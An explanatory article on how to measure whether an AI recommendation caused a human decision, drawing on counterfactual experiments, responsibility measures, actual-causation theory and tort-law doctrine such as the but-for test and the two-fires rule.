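Triantafyllou and colleagues examined failed treatments in which a different action would have had at least an 80% chance of saving the patient. Even when the clinician trusted the AI fairly strongly (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), nearly 40% of the AI actions the researchers selected had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. A hospital that blamed the AI's recommendation for those deaths would therefore miss much of how the harm happened.

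The effect fell to zero when the clinician always accepted the AI's recommendation. A low value can therefore mean that the AI determined the whole treatment, not that it had little influence on the clinician. An older method, which fixes the AI's later actions while working out the clinician's response, gave a positive effect even when the clinician always accepted the AI's recommendation.

The calculation has to assume how chance would have affected the same patient under a different treatment. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that results can be ranked so that a higher random draw never leads to a lower-ranked result, whatever the treatment. In a separate test where they knew the right answer, using the wrong ranking could cause large errors, although the sepsis results stayed similar under five other rankings. The clinician was a computer program with a fixed way of choosing treatments,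 so the results show how the method works but are not evidence about how real clinicians respond to AI.

### Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that needs no rerun. It uses *entropy*, which is a measure of uncertainty. If supervisors investigate half of all referrals, the entropy of their decisions is 1 bit, the most possible for a choice between two actions. If they investigate every referral, it is 0. The measure asks how much uncertainty remains for someone who knows the software's output:

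human share = entropy of the decision, given the software's output ÷ entropy of the decision

Suppose the software flags half of the referrals.

| Flagged referrals investigated | Other referrals investigated | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 72% |
| 90% | 10% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

In the second row, supervisors agree with the software in 80% of cases. Their decisions have an entropy of 1 bit overall and 0.72 bits once the flag is known, so the supervisors' share is 72%.

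Douer and Meyer calculated the human share for an ideal operator of a weapon system who combines the software's classification of a target with their own evidence. The human share fell below 20% when the software was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, meaning better at telling targets from other objects. When the two were equally sensitive, the human share was 40–60% if both were good at this and 60–80% if both were poor at it. Douer and Meyer argue that giving a person the final decision therefore doesn't guarantee meaningful human control.

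*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in two laboratory experiments. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the share calculated from participants' actual choices and with how much participants felt they had contributed. The main exception was participants who were poor at the task and had a system that was much better at it. They relied on the system less than they should have, so their share was higher than the model predicted.

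Like the agreement rate, the measure can't separate influence from independent agreement. In the Dane County bail figures, the judge's share was about 92% when the PSA printout was hidden, so the PSA's share was about 8% even though the judge never saw it. When the printout was visible, the judge's share was about 83%. The nine-point difference is evidence of influence, but neither figure alone would be much use for measuring it.

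The measure also counts randomness as a human contribution. A supervisor who ignored both the software and the file and decided by coin toss would have a share of 100%.

### When the last component is a person

A computer program has no memory of an earlier run unless the analyst restores it, but a supervisor who sees the same file again without the score may remember the score, or remember their decision and repeat it. Memory also makes the usual control, showing the file again with nothing changed, less reliable. The supervisor may look more consistent than they are, so ordinary inconsistency in other comparisons could look like an effect of the AI.

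People also make up for a missing tool. In the Colorado child-protection trial, teams without the risk score could look through a family's old records themselves. Suppose supervisors identify 80 of 100 children in danger with the score, 60 on the first day without it, and 75 after a month of reading the records more carefully. Removing the score means they miss 20 more children at first and 5 more after a month. The first figure is more useful for planning for an outage, and the second for deciding whether to cancel the contract. Supervisors who have come to depend on the score, through the habituation described earlier, may take longer to recover.

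Douer and Meyer's measure assumes that behaviour is stable, so this kind of learning breaks it. They suggest calculating it repeatedly until it settles.

Neural networks can also appear to compensate. When researchers delete a component of a language model, later components often change in ways that partly preserve the model's answer, which is known as *self-repair*. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components were already counteracting the deleted one, and that the deletion removed what they were counteracting rather than switching on a backup.

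Suppose, for example, that a component adds 10 points towards the answer "true", and a later component responds by subtracting 4. Deleting the first component removes both the 10 points and the 4-point subtraction, so the total falls by only 6. An analyst who expected a fall of 10 might think that a backup had supplied the other 4.

Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. They varied the strength of one component's signal in steps, instead of only deleting it, and measured the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units clearly changed in proportion to the signal, with 52 opposing it and 16 reinforcing it. A backup that switched on only after a deletion would have produced a sudden jump instead. The proportional pattern broke down at extreme values. The researchers had also chosen units associated with words for truth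 or falsehood, so the 52-to-16 split may not be typical of language models as a whole.

Something similar could happen in an office. A supervisor who thinks the software exaggerates risk may routinely discount its scores, and removing the scores also removes that discount. Researchers could test for this by giving different supervisors the same file with different scores, or with no score. If decisions changed steadily with the score, that would suggest a fixed discount, while a sudden change when the score was missing would suggest that supervisors had started to work differently. The comparison with neural networks is limited because a supervisor can phone a teacher or search the records for new information, which the networks in these tests couldn't do.

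### Separate groups and factorial trials

The simplest way to prevent people's memory of one version of a case from affecting their decision on another is to show each version to different people. This measures only average effects, and people without the tool can still compensate for its absence.

A *factorial trial* tests several steps at once by using every combination of them. For a ranking and a summary, the company would need four groups of recruiters. Suppose each group sees similar applicants and rejects them at these rates:

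| | Neutral summary | AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20% | 40% |
| AI ranking | 50% | 55% |

Removing the AI ranking from the full system lowers the rejection rate from 55% to 40%, a drop of 15 percentage points, but adding it to the neutral system raises the rate from 20% to 50%, an increase of 30. The ranking's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 22.5 points. The summary's is 12.5 points, and the two values add up to the full 35-point effect. The interaction is −15 points (55 − 50 − 40 + 20), which means the two steps together raise rejections by 15 points less than the sum of their effects when each is added alone. With groups of equal size, estimating an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes about four times as many people.

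Even a perfect factorial trial can't show how the steps combined for each applicant. Suppose nobody is rejected with both steps neutral, half are rejected with either AI step alone, and everyone is rejected with both. The ranking might have caused half of the rejections and the summary the other half. But the same rates would appear if half of the applicants were like the nurse in Office A and half like the nurse in Office B. The interactions of −1 and +1 would cancel out, so the two steps would seem to work independently even though they interacted for every applicant.

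### Simulated decision-makers

A simulated decision-maker can judge the same case thousands of times without remembering it. One approach is to fit a statistical model to past decisions, then change or remove the AI's score and see what the model predicts. But if people always had the score, the past decisions include no examples of what they do without it. The score is also based on the same case records that people read, so the model may be unable to separate a supervisor's response to the score from their response to the family's history.

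A language model can play the supervisor without needing any past decisions, but it may know things a person doesn't or respond to details a person would ignore. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study in which Chen and colleagues gave language models the same wrong claim in different places. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or their memory than when it seemed to come from their own reasoning. The apparent influence of an AI score might therefore depend on where researchers put it in the prompt.

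To trust a simulation, researchers need to know that it matches people's decisions both with and without the AI output. A close match under ordinary conditions isn't enough, because the purpose is to predict what happens when those conditions change. Checking this requires an experiment on people, which the simulation was meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to run a trial on a few combinations of steps and use the simulation for the rest only if it predicts the trial's results. The simulation could still be wrong about the untested combinations.

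A simulation also doesn't solve the fundamental problem of causal inference, even though it produces both potential decisions for every case. A trial on people can check only how often the simulated supervisor investigates with and without the flag. If both rates matched those of the real supervisors in the earlier child-protection example, the simulated supervisor might still change its decision in 12% of cases while the real supervisors changed theirs in 20%, and the trial couldn't reveal the error.

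## Whether the AI made the difference in one particular decision

Suppose a supervisor investigates one of the 100 flagged families from the earlier child-protection example, and the parents ask whether the flag was the reason. A trial would show that the flag raised the investigation rate from 55% to 65%. But the parents want to know about their own case, and whether the supervisor would have investigated them without the flag.

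Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, call this the difference between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. In their example, a trial finds that 30% of headaches go away within half an hour if people take aspirin, and 12% if they don't. That is enough for Ann to decide whether to take an aspirin. If she has already taken one and recovered, and wonders whether the aspirin was responsible, the trial helps less, because she needs to know whether her own headache would have gone away without it.

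### The probability of necessity

The *probability of necessity* is the probability that a person who made a decision with the AI step would not have made it without that step. In the example, supervisors investigated 65 families with the flag, and they investigated 15 of those only because of it. For a family picked at random from the 65, the probability of necessity is 15 ÷ 65, or 23%.

Nobody can count those 15 families directly, but Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how closely a randomised trial can estimate the answer. If supervisors investigate a fraction p₁ of cases with the flag and p₀ without it, the limits are:

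lower limit = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁, or 0 if this is negative

upper limit = (the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

In the example, the trial results are consistent with the flag having caused anywhere from 10 to 45 of the 65 investigations, so the limits are 10 ÷ 65 (15%) and 45 ÷ 65 (69%). Tian and Pearl proved that the trial data alone can't give narrower limits.

The lower limit is exact if the flag never discourages an investigation, because the flag would then have produced 10 of the 65 investigations, and the probability of necessity would be 15%. In the example, however, the flag prevented five investigations, so an expert witness who assumed it prevented none would tell the parents 15% when the true figure is 23%.

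If the AI step more than doubles how often people make a decision, the lower limit on the probability that it made the difference is above 50%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used this doubling as a criterion for responsibility, because civil cases are usually decided on what is more likely than not. Dawid and colleagues stress that the probability can also be above 50% when the increase is smaller. The flag raised investigations by a factor of only 1.18, but the upper limit is 69%, so we can't rule out from the trial that the flag probably made the difference.

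The limits can be just as wide in practice. When the bail tool in Dane County recommended cash bail, showing the judge the printout raised the use of cash bail by 8.3 percentage points, to about 52%. For an arrestee who received cash bail after such a printout, the probability of necessity is between 16% and 100%. The limits are much closer together for the strongest effect in the hiring experiment with biased recommendations, where participants favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time, compared with about half the time without AI. Those rates give limits of 44% and 56%. Even with an influence that strong, it would be hard to say whether the AI determined a particular choice.

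### Fitting the figure to the case

Information about the case can narrow the limits, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. In the earlier example, half of the 100 families had a previous record with the agency. Supervisors investigated 45 of those 50 families with the flag and 30 without it. The limits for an investigated family with a record are therefore 33% (15 ÷ 45) and 44% (20 ÷ 45). For a family without a record, the investigation rate was lower with the flag than without it, and the limits are 0% and 100%.

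The full table, which nobody would have in practice, shows that the flag produced 15 investigations in total. At least 15 must have been of families with a record, so all 15 were. The probability of necessity is therefore 33% for an investigated family with a record and zero for one without, and the overall figure of 23% is wrong for both.

Records of ordinary use can also help when people choose for themselves whether to use something. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, 16 of every 1,000 patients in a trial die with a drug and 14 die without it. The trial alone shows only that the probability of necessity is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and 2 die, while 1,000 avoid it and 28 die. At the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken it. Those 28 are the patients who avoided the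 drug and died, so both patients who died after taking it would have survived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

Tian and Pearl chose numbers that give an exact answer, which real data would rarely do. But an agency whose supervisors decide for themselves when to open a risk score could use the same method. It would need both a trial and ordinary records that cover the same kinds of cases.

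Dawid and colleagues set out three further assumptions needed to apply any of these figures to one family. The trial has to be a fair comparison among families with the same known features. The family has to be comparable with those in the trial. Nothing unknown to the analyst may connect the supervisor's use of the flag with what they would have decided. A supervisor who opens a score only when unsure breaks the last condition, because opening it is a sign that the decision could have gone either way.

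The supervisor may not have seen the flag. Dawid and colleagues account for this by multiplying the probability of necessity by the probability that the person was exposed, given the outcome. If there is an 80% chance that the supervisor saw the flag, 23% becomes about 18% (0.8 × 23%).

### Actual causation

Under the probability of necessity, the flag counts as a cause only if the supervisor would have decided differently without it. This test gives odd answers when something else would have produced the same result. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl) describes two fires approaching a house. Fire A burns it down just before fire B arrives. Fire A fails the test because the house would have burned down anyway, but most people would say that fire A destroyed it.

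They propose a definition of *actual causation* that agrees with this judgment. Roughly, an event caused an outcome if both happened and the outcome depended on the event, either in the actual circumstances or after some change to them. If fire B had never started, whether the house burned down would have depended on fire A, so fire A is a cause.

The same reasoning would also make fire B a cause, so Halpern and Pearl restrict which changes the analyst may consider. With the event in place, the outcome must still follow after the change, even if the analyst restores parts of what really happened. Fire B fails this test because the house survives if fire A never starts and fire B, as really happened, never reaches the house.

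The definition separates two faults in Office A, the nurse's low ranking and the licence missing from her summary. They had equal Shapley values in the previous section because each was enough for a rejection. In a simple model with only the ranking, the summary and the rejection, both faults are causes, because each would have been decisive if the other had been corrected.

But because the software ranked her 80th, the recruiter never opened her summary. A more detailed model includes a step in which the recruiter rejects someone because of their summary, and that step did not happen here. To make the summary matter, the analyst has to imagine a corrected ranking. If they then keep the fact that the recruiter did not reject her over the summary, she gets an interview despite the missing licence. The faulty summary therefore fails the test in the same way as fire B, and only the ranking is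 a cause.

So the answer depends on the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model better describes the events, as lawyers already do. This seems right for the nurse, since a log might show whether the recruiter opened her summary. But when nobody recorded the relevant step, we can't tell from the definition which model is correct.

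Actual causation can also distinguish between families whom supervisors would have investigated with or without the flag. Suppose one supervisor investigates whenever a file contains a flag or a report of a bruise, and this file has both. Another supervisor ignores flags. Neither would have decided differently without the flag, so a count of changed decisions leaves out both cases. But the flag is an actual cause of the first supervisor's decision, because it would have been decisive without the bruise report, while the flag played no part in the second supervisor's decision.

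### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, extend this definition to measure how close a cause came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one voter is decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner is already decisive and has a degree of 1. Something that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

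Suppose a panel of two people and one AI system decides by majority vote whether to refuse a benefit claim, and the panel refuses it.

| Vote to refuse | AI's vote | Other votes that must change (k) | AI's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | Refuse | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2–1 | Refuse | 0 | 1 |
| 2–1 | Grant | Not a cause | 0 |

The members' degrees can add up to more than 1. After a 3–0 vote, each member, including the AI, has a degree of 1/2, so the degrees add up to 1.5. After a 2–1 vote they add up to 2. A degree of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that the AI has half of the responsibility. Shares that add up to the whole would need something like the Shapley value, which is one third for each member after a unanimous vote.

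The figures in the table also assume that the members vote independently. Suppose the AI votes first and one of the human members always copies its vote. If the AI had voted to grant the claim, that person would have too, and the panel would have granted it 2–1. The AI's degree of responsibility after the 3–0 vote is then 1, not 1/2. The voting record is the same in both cases, so using the formula requires knowing how the human members would have voted without the AI.

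Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which they define as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that a court might consider what someone should have known instead of what they did know, so a doctor who never learned of a drug's well-documented side effects could still be to blame for a death.

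### Avoidable and inevitable errors

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, propose rules for a system in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and refers the rest to a person. They call an error *avoidable* if a person deciding alone would not have made it, and *inevitable* if that person would have made it too. They tested the idea on chest X-rays, with these results:

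| Type of error | Did the AI refer the case? | Who is responsible | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | No | The AI and the designers of the referral rule | 73 |
| Inevitable | No | The AI and the designers of the referral rule | 83 |
| Inevitable | Yes | The person | 2 |

The split between avoidable and inevitable errors does measure causation, because it compares the system with a person working alone. A person reading every X-ray would have avoided only 73 of the 158 errors (46%). But under the rules, the AI and its designers are responsible for 156 of them (99%). In 83 of those 156 cases, a referral would have made no difference. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this, and justify the rule by arguing that a responsible AI should always consider the possible benefit of asking for help.

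Their rules therefore assign blame, and they are defensible for that purpose, since a doctor who skips an important check may be at fault even if the check would have found nothing. But a lawyer who presented 99% as the share of errors the AI caused would be giving more than twice the true figure.

The researchers could sort the errors only because their "doctor" was a second, stronger AI model, which they could run on any image. With a real doctor, nobody would know which of the errors on unreferred images the doctor would also have made.

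The rules also don't properly cover cases where the AI misleads the person. Suppose the AI refers an X-ray to a doctor along with its own uncertain reading, and the doctor follows that reading and makes a mistake they would not have made alone. This error is avoidable by definition. But Qi and colleagues blame the AI for avoidable errors on the grounds that it should have referred the case, and in this example the AI did refer it.

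### Evidence from the case itself

A trial gives a starting probability, which evidence about the particular decision can raise or lower. Suppose supervisors record a provisional decision before they see the flag, and the agency interviews them afterwards. The table uses invented numbers to show how often two kinds of evidence might turn up among the 65 investigated families.

| Evidence | Investigated only with the flag (15) | Investigated either way (50) | Probability that the flag made the difference |
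|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 50 | 23% |
| Provisional decision was not to investigate | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| Supervisor later says that the flag made no difference | 9 | 45 | 17% |

The provisional decision is strong evidence because a supervisor who would have investigated anyway rarely starts by recording a decision not to investigate. The later denial is weak evidence because supervisors would often make it whether or not the AI had changed their decision.

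Even a recorded first judgment leaves some doubt about whether the AI made the difference, because people change their minds without any advice. In the study mentioned earlier, ten radiology residents read mammograms alone and then with AI (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*). They changed 216 of 2,230 grades. When the AI rated a breast as highly suspicious, residents raised their grade 63 times and lowered it 3 times.

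If increases and decreases were equally likely on a second look without the AI, only about 3 of the 63 increases would have happened anyway, and the AI would be the likely cause of almost any one of them. But a resident who had missed something suspicious might well have noticed it four weeks later even without the AI. Cîrlig and colleagues could not check this because they had no group that repeated the task without AI. Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment also lacked such a group.

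### Logs and timing

It is easier to rule out influence with software logs than to prove it. If a supervisor never opened a score and nobody told them what it was, its content can't have influenced them. The same is true if they entered a final decision before opening the score. But a supervisor who opened a score may not have read it, or may have read it and dismissed it.

Decision time is harder to interpret, because a quick decision after a flag may mean that the supervisor simply accepted the flag or that the case was easy. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams in child-protection meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, spent about 12 minutes on the average referral. The few referrals that took less than five minutes stood out as unambiguous.

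### Transcripts from Douglas County

The same study draws on recordings from the Douglas County trial, which randomly gave some teams access to a risk score from 1 to 20. The agency told those teams to discuss each referral and reach an initial assessment before opening the score. A transcript can therefore show what the same people thought before and after seeing the score, a few minutes apart.

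Eiermann and colleagues examined usable transcripts from 41 meetings, covering 207 referrals, and found two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because important information was missing. After they saw a score of 16, one worker urged the others to reconsider because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open referral about the child. After seeing a score of 20, a worker said they were not comfortable with that decision, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation.

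The rate of 2 in 207, about 1%, underestimates how often a visible score changed a decision, because only some of the teams had access to scores and the software produced none for some referrals that arrived after 5 p.m. If half of the referrals had a visible score, the rate would be about 2%.

The transcripts could also miss some of the score's influence, because they show only what people said and not whether a worker silently changed their mind. When a score matched the team's view, workers treated it as confirmation and moved on. Without that reassurance, some teams might have kept talking and reached a different decision. Workers also tried to guess scores before opening them, so an expected score could have affected the discussion. But the worker in the first case was already "on the fence" and might have spoken up without the score. The workers also knew that researchers were recording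 them, which could have made them rely on the score more or less than usual.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, and treat this as further evidence that the scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This result adds little, because an association would measure only agreement, and a few changed decisions among 207 would be too few to affect it noticeably. The transcripts are much better evidence. Teams often explained why they disagreed with a score and kept their original decision, for example because the family's problems were in the past or because social workers were already involved.

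### What people say afterwards

Without a recording, a court or auditor may have to ask the decision-maker whether the AI made the difference. The best-known argument for doubting the answer comes from a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgments and instead give explanations that sound plausible. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% picked the pair on the far right, compared with the 25% expected if position made no difference. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked.

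By the limits given at the beginning of this section, if 40% chose the right-hand pair and 25% would have done so anyway, position made the difference for at least 37.5% of those who chose it (15 ÷ 40). Many of their denials must therefore have been wrong, but any one shopper may have been right.

Critics accepted that people make such mistakes but disputed how general they are. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that researchers should ask when, rather than whether, people can report accurately on their own thinking. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people are more reliable when they report what they are attending to at the time than when they explain it later. If so, a note that a supervisor writes while deciding should be better evidence than testimony given a year later.

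The choice of answers offered can also affect what people report. Cîrlig and colleagues asked residents why they had changed each of 216 grades, and gave them only three options. Residents said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked in 37% of cases, that they trusted the AI over their own first judgment in 32%, and "other or unclear" in 31%. Both specific options credited the AI, so a resident who had simply changed their mind on a second look had to choose "other or unclear". The answers may therefore overstate the AI's influence.

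People may also answer a question about influence as if it were about authority. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Most felt that hiring decisions were entirely their own, but many used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, or to summarise interviews for the manager who would decide. One recruiter moved the applicants that an AI agent had approved to the next stage "almost blindly", but still felt in control because they were responsible for the result and the software followed their instructions.

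Surati and colleagues conclude that AI had a large influence that the recruiters did not recognise. The interviews make this plausible but don't measure it, because nobody knows whom these recruiters would have chosen without the software. The sample was also small and self-selected, with 19 of the 22 participants coming from messages sent to 560 people. The recruiter with the AI agent was right about having the final say, but that could be true even if the software had determined every name on the list.

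## Causation in tort law

Parents who suspect that a flag led to their investigation could sue. Under tort law, people can claim compensation for civil wrongs such as negligence, but must usually prove that the defendant's wrongful conduct caused the harm. Lawyers divide this into two questions. *Factual causation* concerns whether the harm would have happened without the wrongful conduct. *Scope of liability*, which older cases call proximate or legal cause, concerns whether the harm is closely enough connected to the risk that made the conduct wrongful.

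Suppose a company carelessly lets its software display wrong scores, and one of them leads a supervisor to send an investigator to a family's home. On the way, the investigator's car hits a cyclist. The wrong score is a factual cause of the accident, because the car would otherwise have been somewhere else. But a court is unlikely to hold the company liable to the cyclist, because the risk created by wrong scores is bad decisions about families, not traffic accidents. Experiments mainly help with factual causation, because the scope of liability depends largely on which harms a court thinks a defendant should answer for.

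### The but-for test

A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the result would have been different. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained the test in *Doull v. Foster* (2021). A nurse practitioner had attributed a patient's breathlessness to asthma and allergies when the patient had blood clots in her lungs, and the patient later died of the resulting disease. A defence expert testified that the disease was already too advanced for an earlier diagnosis to change the outcome. The jury decided that the nurse practitioner had been negligent in missing the clots but that this had not caused the death, so the family lost.

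A but-for cause doesn't have to be the only cause of an outcome. In Office B, from the earlier hiring example, the nurse would have got an interview if either her ranking or her summary had been right, so each fault is a but-for cause of her rejection.

The test compares the same two potential decisions as the rest of this subject, but "without" has a narrower meaning in law. It means without the wrongful conduct, which may be an error in the software rather than the software itself. In the earlier ranking example, a vendor could truthfully tell a court that its ranking gets interviews for more well-qualified applicants than a random order would. But if the claim is that the vendor carelessly left errors in the ranking, the right comparison is with the corrected version, and an experiment that only withholds the ranking would not measure the effect of those errors.

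### Proof on the balance of probabilities

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. American lawyers call this standard a preponderance of the evidence. The probability of necessity is the measure that fits it. In the child-protection example, 15 of the 65 investigated families (23%) would not have been investigated without the flag. If that were the only evidence, all 65 families would lose, including those 15. If the number were 39 (60%), all 65 would win, including the 26 who would have been investigated anyway.

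Some courts avoid this all-or-nothing result by treating a lost chance as the harm. In *Chaplin v Hicks*, an English contract case from 1911, a theatre manager had promised acting jobs to 12 of 50 finalists in a newspaper beauty contest, but didn't give one finalist a fair opportunity to attend the selection. Nobody could say whether she would have won, but she received damages for the lost chance. Massachusetts has allowed similar claims in some medical cases since *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

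An average effect is well suited to a lost-chance claim. If a randomised trial shows that a faulty summary lowers similar applicants' chances of an interview from 30% to 10%, applicants with faulty summaries have lost 20 percentage points on average. The remaining difficulty is mostly legal, because courts accept lost-chance claims in only a few kinds of case.

### Why courts look for a doubled rate

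As the previous section showed, a trial gives the exact probability of necessity if an AI output never works in reverse, meaning that it never prevents a decision it was supposed to encourage. Another way to write that result is:

probability of necessity = 1 − 1 ÷ rate ratio

The rate ratio is the rate of a decision with the AI output divided by its rate without the output. If the ratio is 2, half of the decisions made with the output happened because of it. The "more likely than not" standard therefore requires a ratio above 2.

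Courts mostly use this reasoning in cases about toxic substances. A draft comment in the third *Restatement of the Law, Torts* reports that courts have generally let a jury decide whether a substance caused a person's disease if exposure more than doubles the rate of that disease. The *Restatements* are influential summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics.

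For the flagged families, the ratio is 65 ÷ 55, or 1.18, which gives the same 15% as before. The flag cannot meet the doubling test, because twice 55% is more than 100%. Even if supervisors investigated every flagged family, the 15% would rise only to 45% (1 − 55 ÷ 100). Software also cannot meet the test for any other decision that people would make at least half the time without it, and rejecting a job applicant is usually such a decision.

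The formula can also produce very different results for different groups in the same experiment. One example is the breast-imaging experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, which compared misleading risk estimates with sensible ones, as a court would need to. The last column below is calculated from their published results.

| | Wrong next step, sensible estimate | Wrong next step, misleading estimate | Rate ratio | Probability that the misleading estimate made the difference |
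|---|---|---|---|---|
| All residents | 16.0% | 32.7% | 2.0 | 51% |
| Early in training | 22.7% | 54.7% | 2.4 | 59% |
| Advanced | 9.3% | 10.7% | 1.1 | 13% |

A lawyer suing over an error by an advanced resident could cite the first row to argue that the estimate probably caused the error. The last row, which is much closer to that resident's situation, suggests that it probably did not. A court could not rely on either figure, because the experiment had only 20 residents and used invented cases.

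### Objections to using group rates for one person

The Institute's draft comment warns against treating a doubled rate as a requirement. A person may differ from the study's subjects in age, health or amount of exposure, and ruling out other known causes can raise the probability that the exposure caused the harm. The increase needed may therefore be less or more than a doubling, depending on the case. An AI case has similar evidence, such as a provisional decision recorded before the supervisor saw the flag.

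The formula also gives too low a figure if the output sometimes has the opposite effect, as the flag did in the child-protection example. A ratio below 2 therefore doesn't prove that the output probably made no difference.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected that a rate ratio can miss cases in which exposure makes a harm happen sooner than it otherwise would have. A ratio could miss the same effect in AI-assisted decisions. Suppose supervisors would eventually investigate 60 of 100 families without an AI flag, but the flag makes them investigate 30 of those 60 six months sooner. A study that counted investigations over several years would find a ratio of 1, even though the flag made half of them happen earlier. Whether an earlier investigation counts as harm is a separate question.

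Some lawyers and philosophers object to deciding any case on bare statistics, however precise. In a hypothetical by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid to get in. Each spectator has a 50.1% probability of having sneaked in, yet it seems wrong for the organiser to win a case against every one of them, including the 499 who paid. The objection has some force, but it would be odd to reject group rates altogether, because a court that hears nothing about how often an AI flag changes decisions has to rely on its own guess or the supervisor's recollection.

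Two causes of the same harm can each have a probability of causation above 50%. In an example from the Institute's draft, asbestos multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 5, smoking multiplies it by 12, and both together multiply it by 60. For a smoker who worked with asbestos, the asbestos raised the risk from 12 to 60 times the baseline, so the probability that it caused the cancer is 80% (1 − 12 ÷ 60). The same calculation for smoking gives 92% (1 − 5 ÷ 60). The two add up to more than 100% because most of these cancers needed both causes. A factorial trial of a ranking and a summary could give a similar result, with each step more likely than not to have caused a rejection.

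### Two fires

The but-for test fails when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm alone. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920), a fire started by a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the claimant's property. If either fire alone would have destroyed the property, neither was a but-for cause, and the railway could escape liability because of the other fire. The court refused to accept that result.

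Section 27 of the Third Restatement, published in 2010, adopts the same rule. If several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. The rule applies even if the other cause was innocent, such as a fire started by lightning. Sebok (2024), a torts scholar, describes the section as firmly endorsing *Anderson*.

In Office A, a low ranking and a faulty summary were each enough to cause the nurse's rejection. The full set of reruns described earlier, with each fault alone and with neither, is therefore the measurement that matches section 27.

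Reruns can't show whether both causes actually influenced the decision. Evidence of that may have to come from a log, or from the recruiter's testimony about whether they ever opened the summary. It is also hard to know whether a reason would have been sufficient by itself for a human decision-maker. A supervisor may sincerely but wrongly believe that a bruise report would have been enough without the flag.

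### The rise and fall of the "substantial factor"

In the original legal sense, a *substantial factor* is something that contributed significantly to a harm. The first two Restatements, from the 1930s and 1965, used the phrase to handle cases like the two fires. Under the second Restatement, a negligent act could be a substantial factor if it and another force were each sufficient to cause the harm.

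But both Restatements also required the act to be a substantial factor in every negligence case, and in nearly all cases it had to be a but-for cause as well. "Substantial factor" therefore described both the exception and the general rule. Some courts treated it as little more than another name for the but-for test. In a Louisiana railway case reproduced in Open Casebook's *Cause-in-Fact*, a train was exceeding its 25-mile-per-hour limit when it hit a car. The court considered the excess speed a substantial factor if the collision would not have happened without it.

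The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court abandoned the phrase "substantial factor" in most cases for three main reasons. A jury might think that "substantial" requires more than a but-for cause, and wrongly excuse someone whose small mistake was necessary for the harm. A jury might also be so struck by someone's carelessness that it never considers whether the carelessness made any difference. Finally, jurors might read the word as a reason to mix the factual question with a judgment about who deserves to pay, which belongs under scope of liability. The Third Restatement dropped the phrase for similar reasons. Its section 26 states the but-for test, and section 27 covers multiple sufficient causes.

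The Massachusetts court kept the phrase "substantial factor" for cases involving asbestos and other toxic substances, where a claimant often can't show which exposures were necessary to cause the harm. The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health-law centre at Harvard, notes that people have confused these cases with the two-fires cases because courts use the same words for both. California's standard jury instruction also keeps the phrase. It defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. In ordinary cases, it adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

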